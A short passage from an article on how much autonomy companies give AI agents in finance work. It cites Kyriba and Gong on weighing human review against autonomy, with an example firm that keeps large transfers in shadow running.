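Too narrow a mandate can also waste money. Kyriba warns that too much human review turns the agent into an expensive adviser. But it also says companies shouldn't expect every process to reach full autonomy, because in some, a person's knowledge of the context is part of the control. Gong likewise argues that the value of agents comes from widening the range of actions a firm can safely delegate, not from giving them as much autonomy as possible. The example company can stay at stage 4 for small transfers and keep larger ones in shadow running, then reconsider when its business grows or testing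 becomes cheaper.
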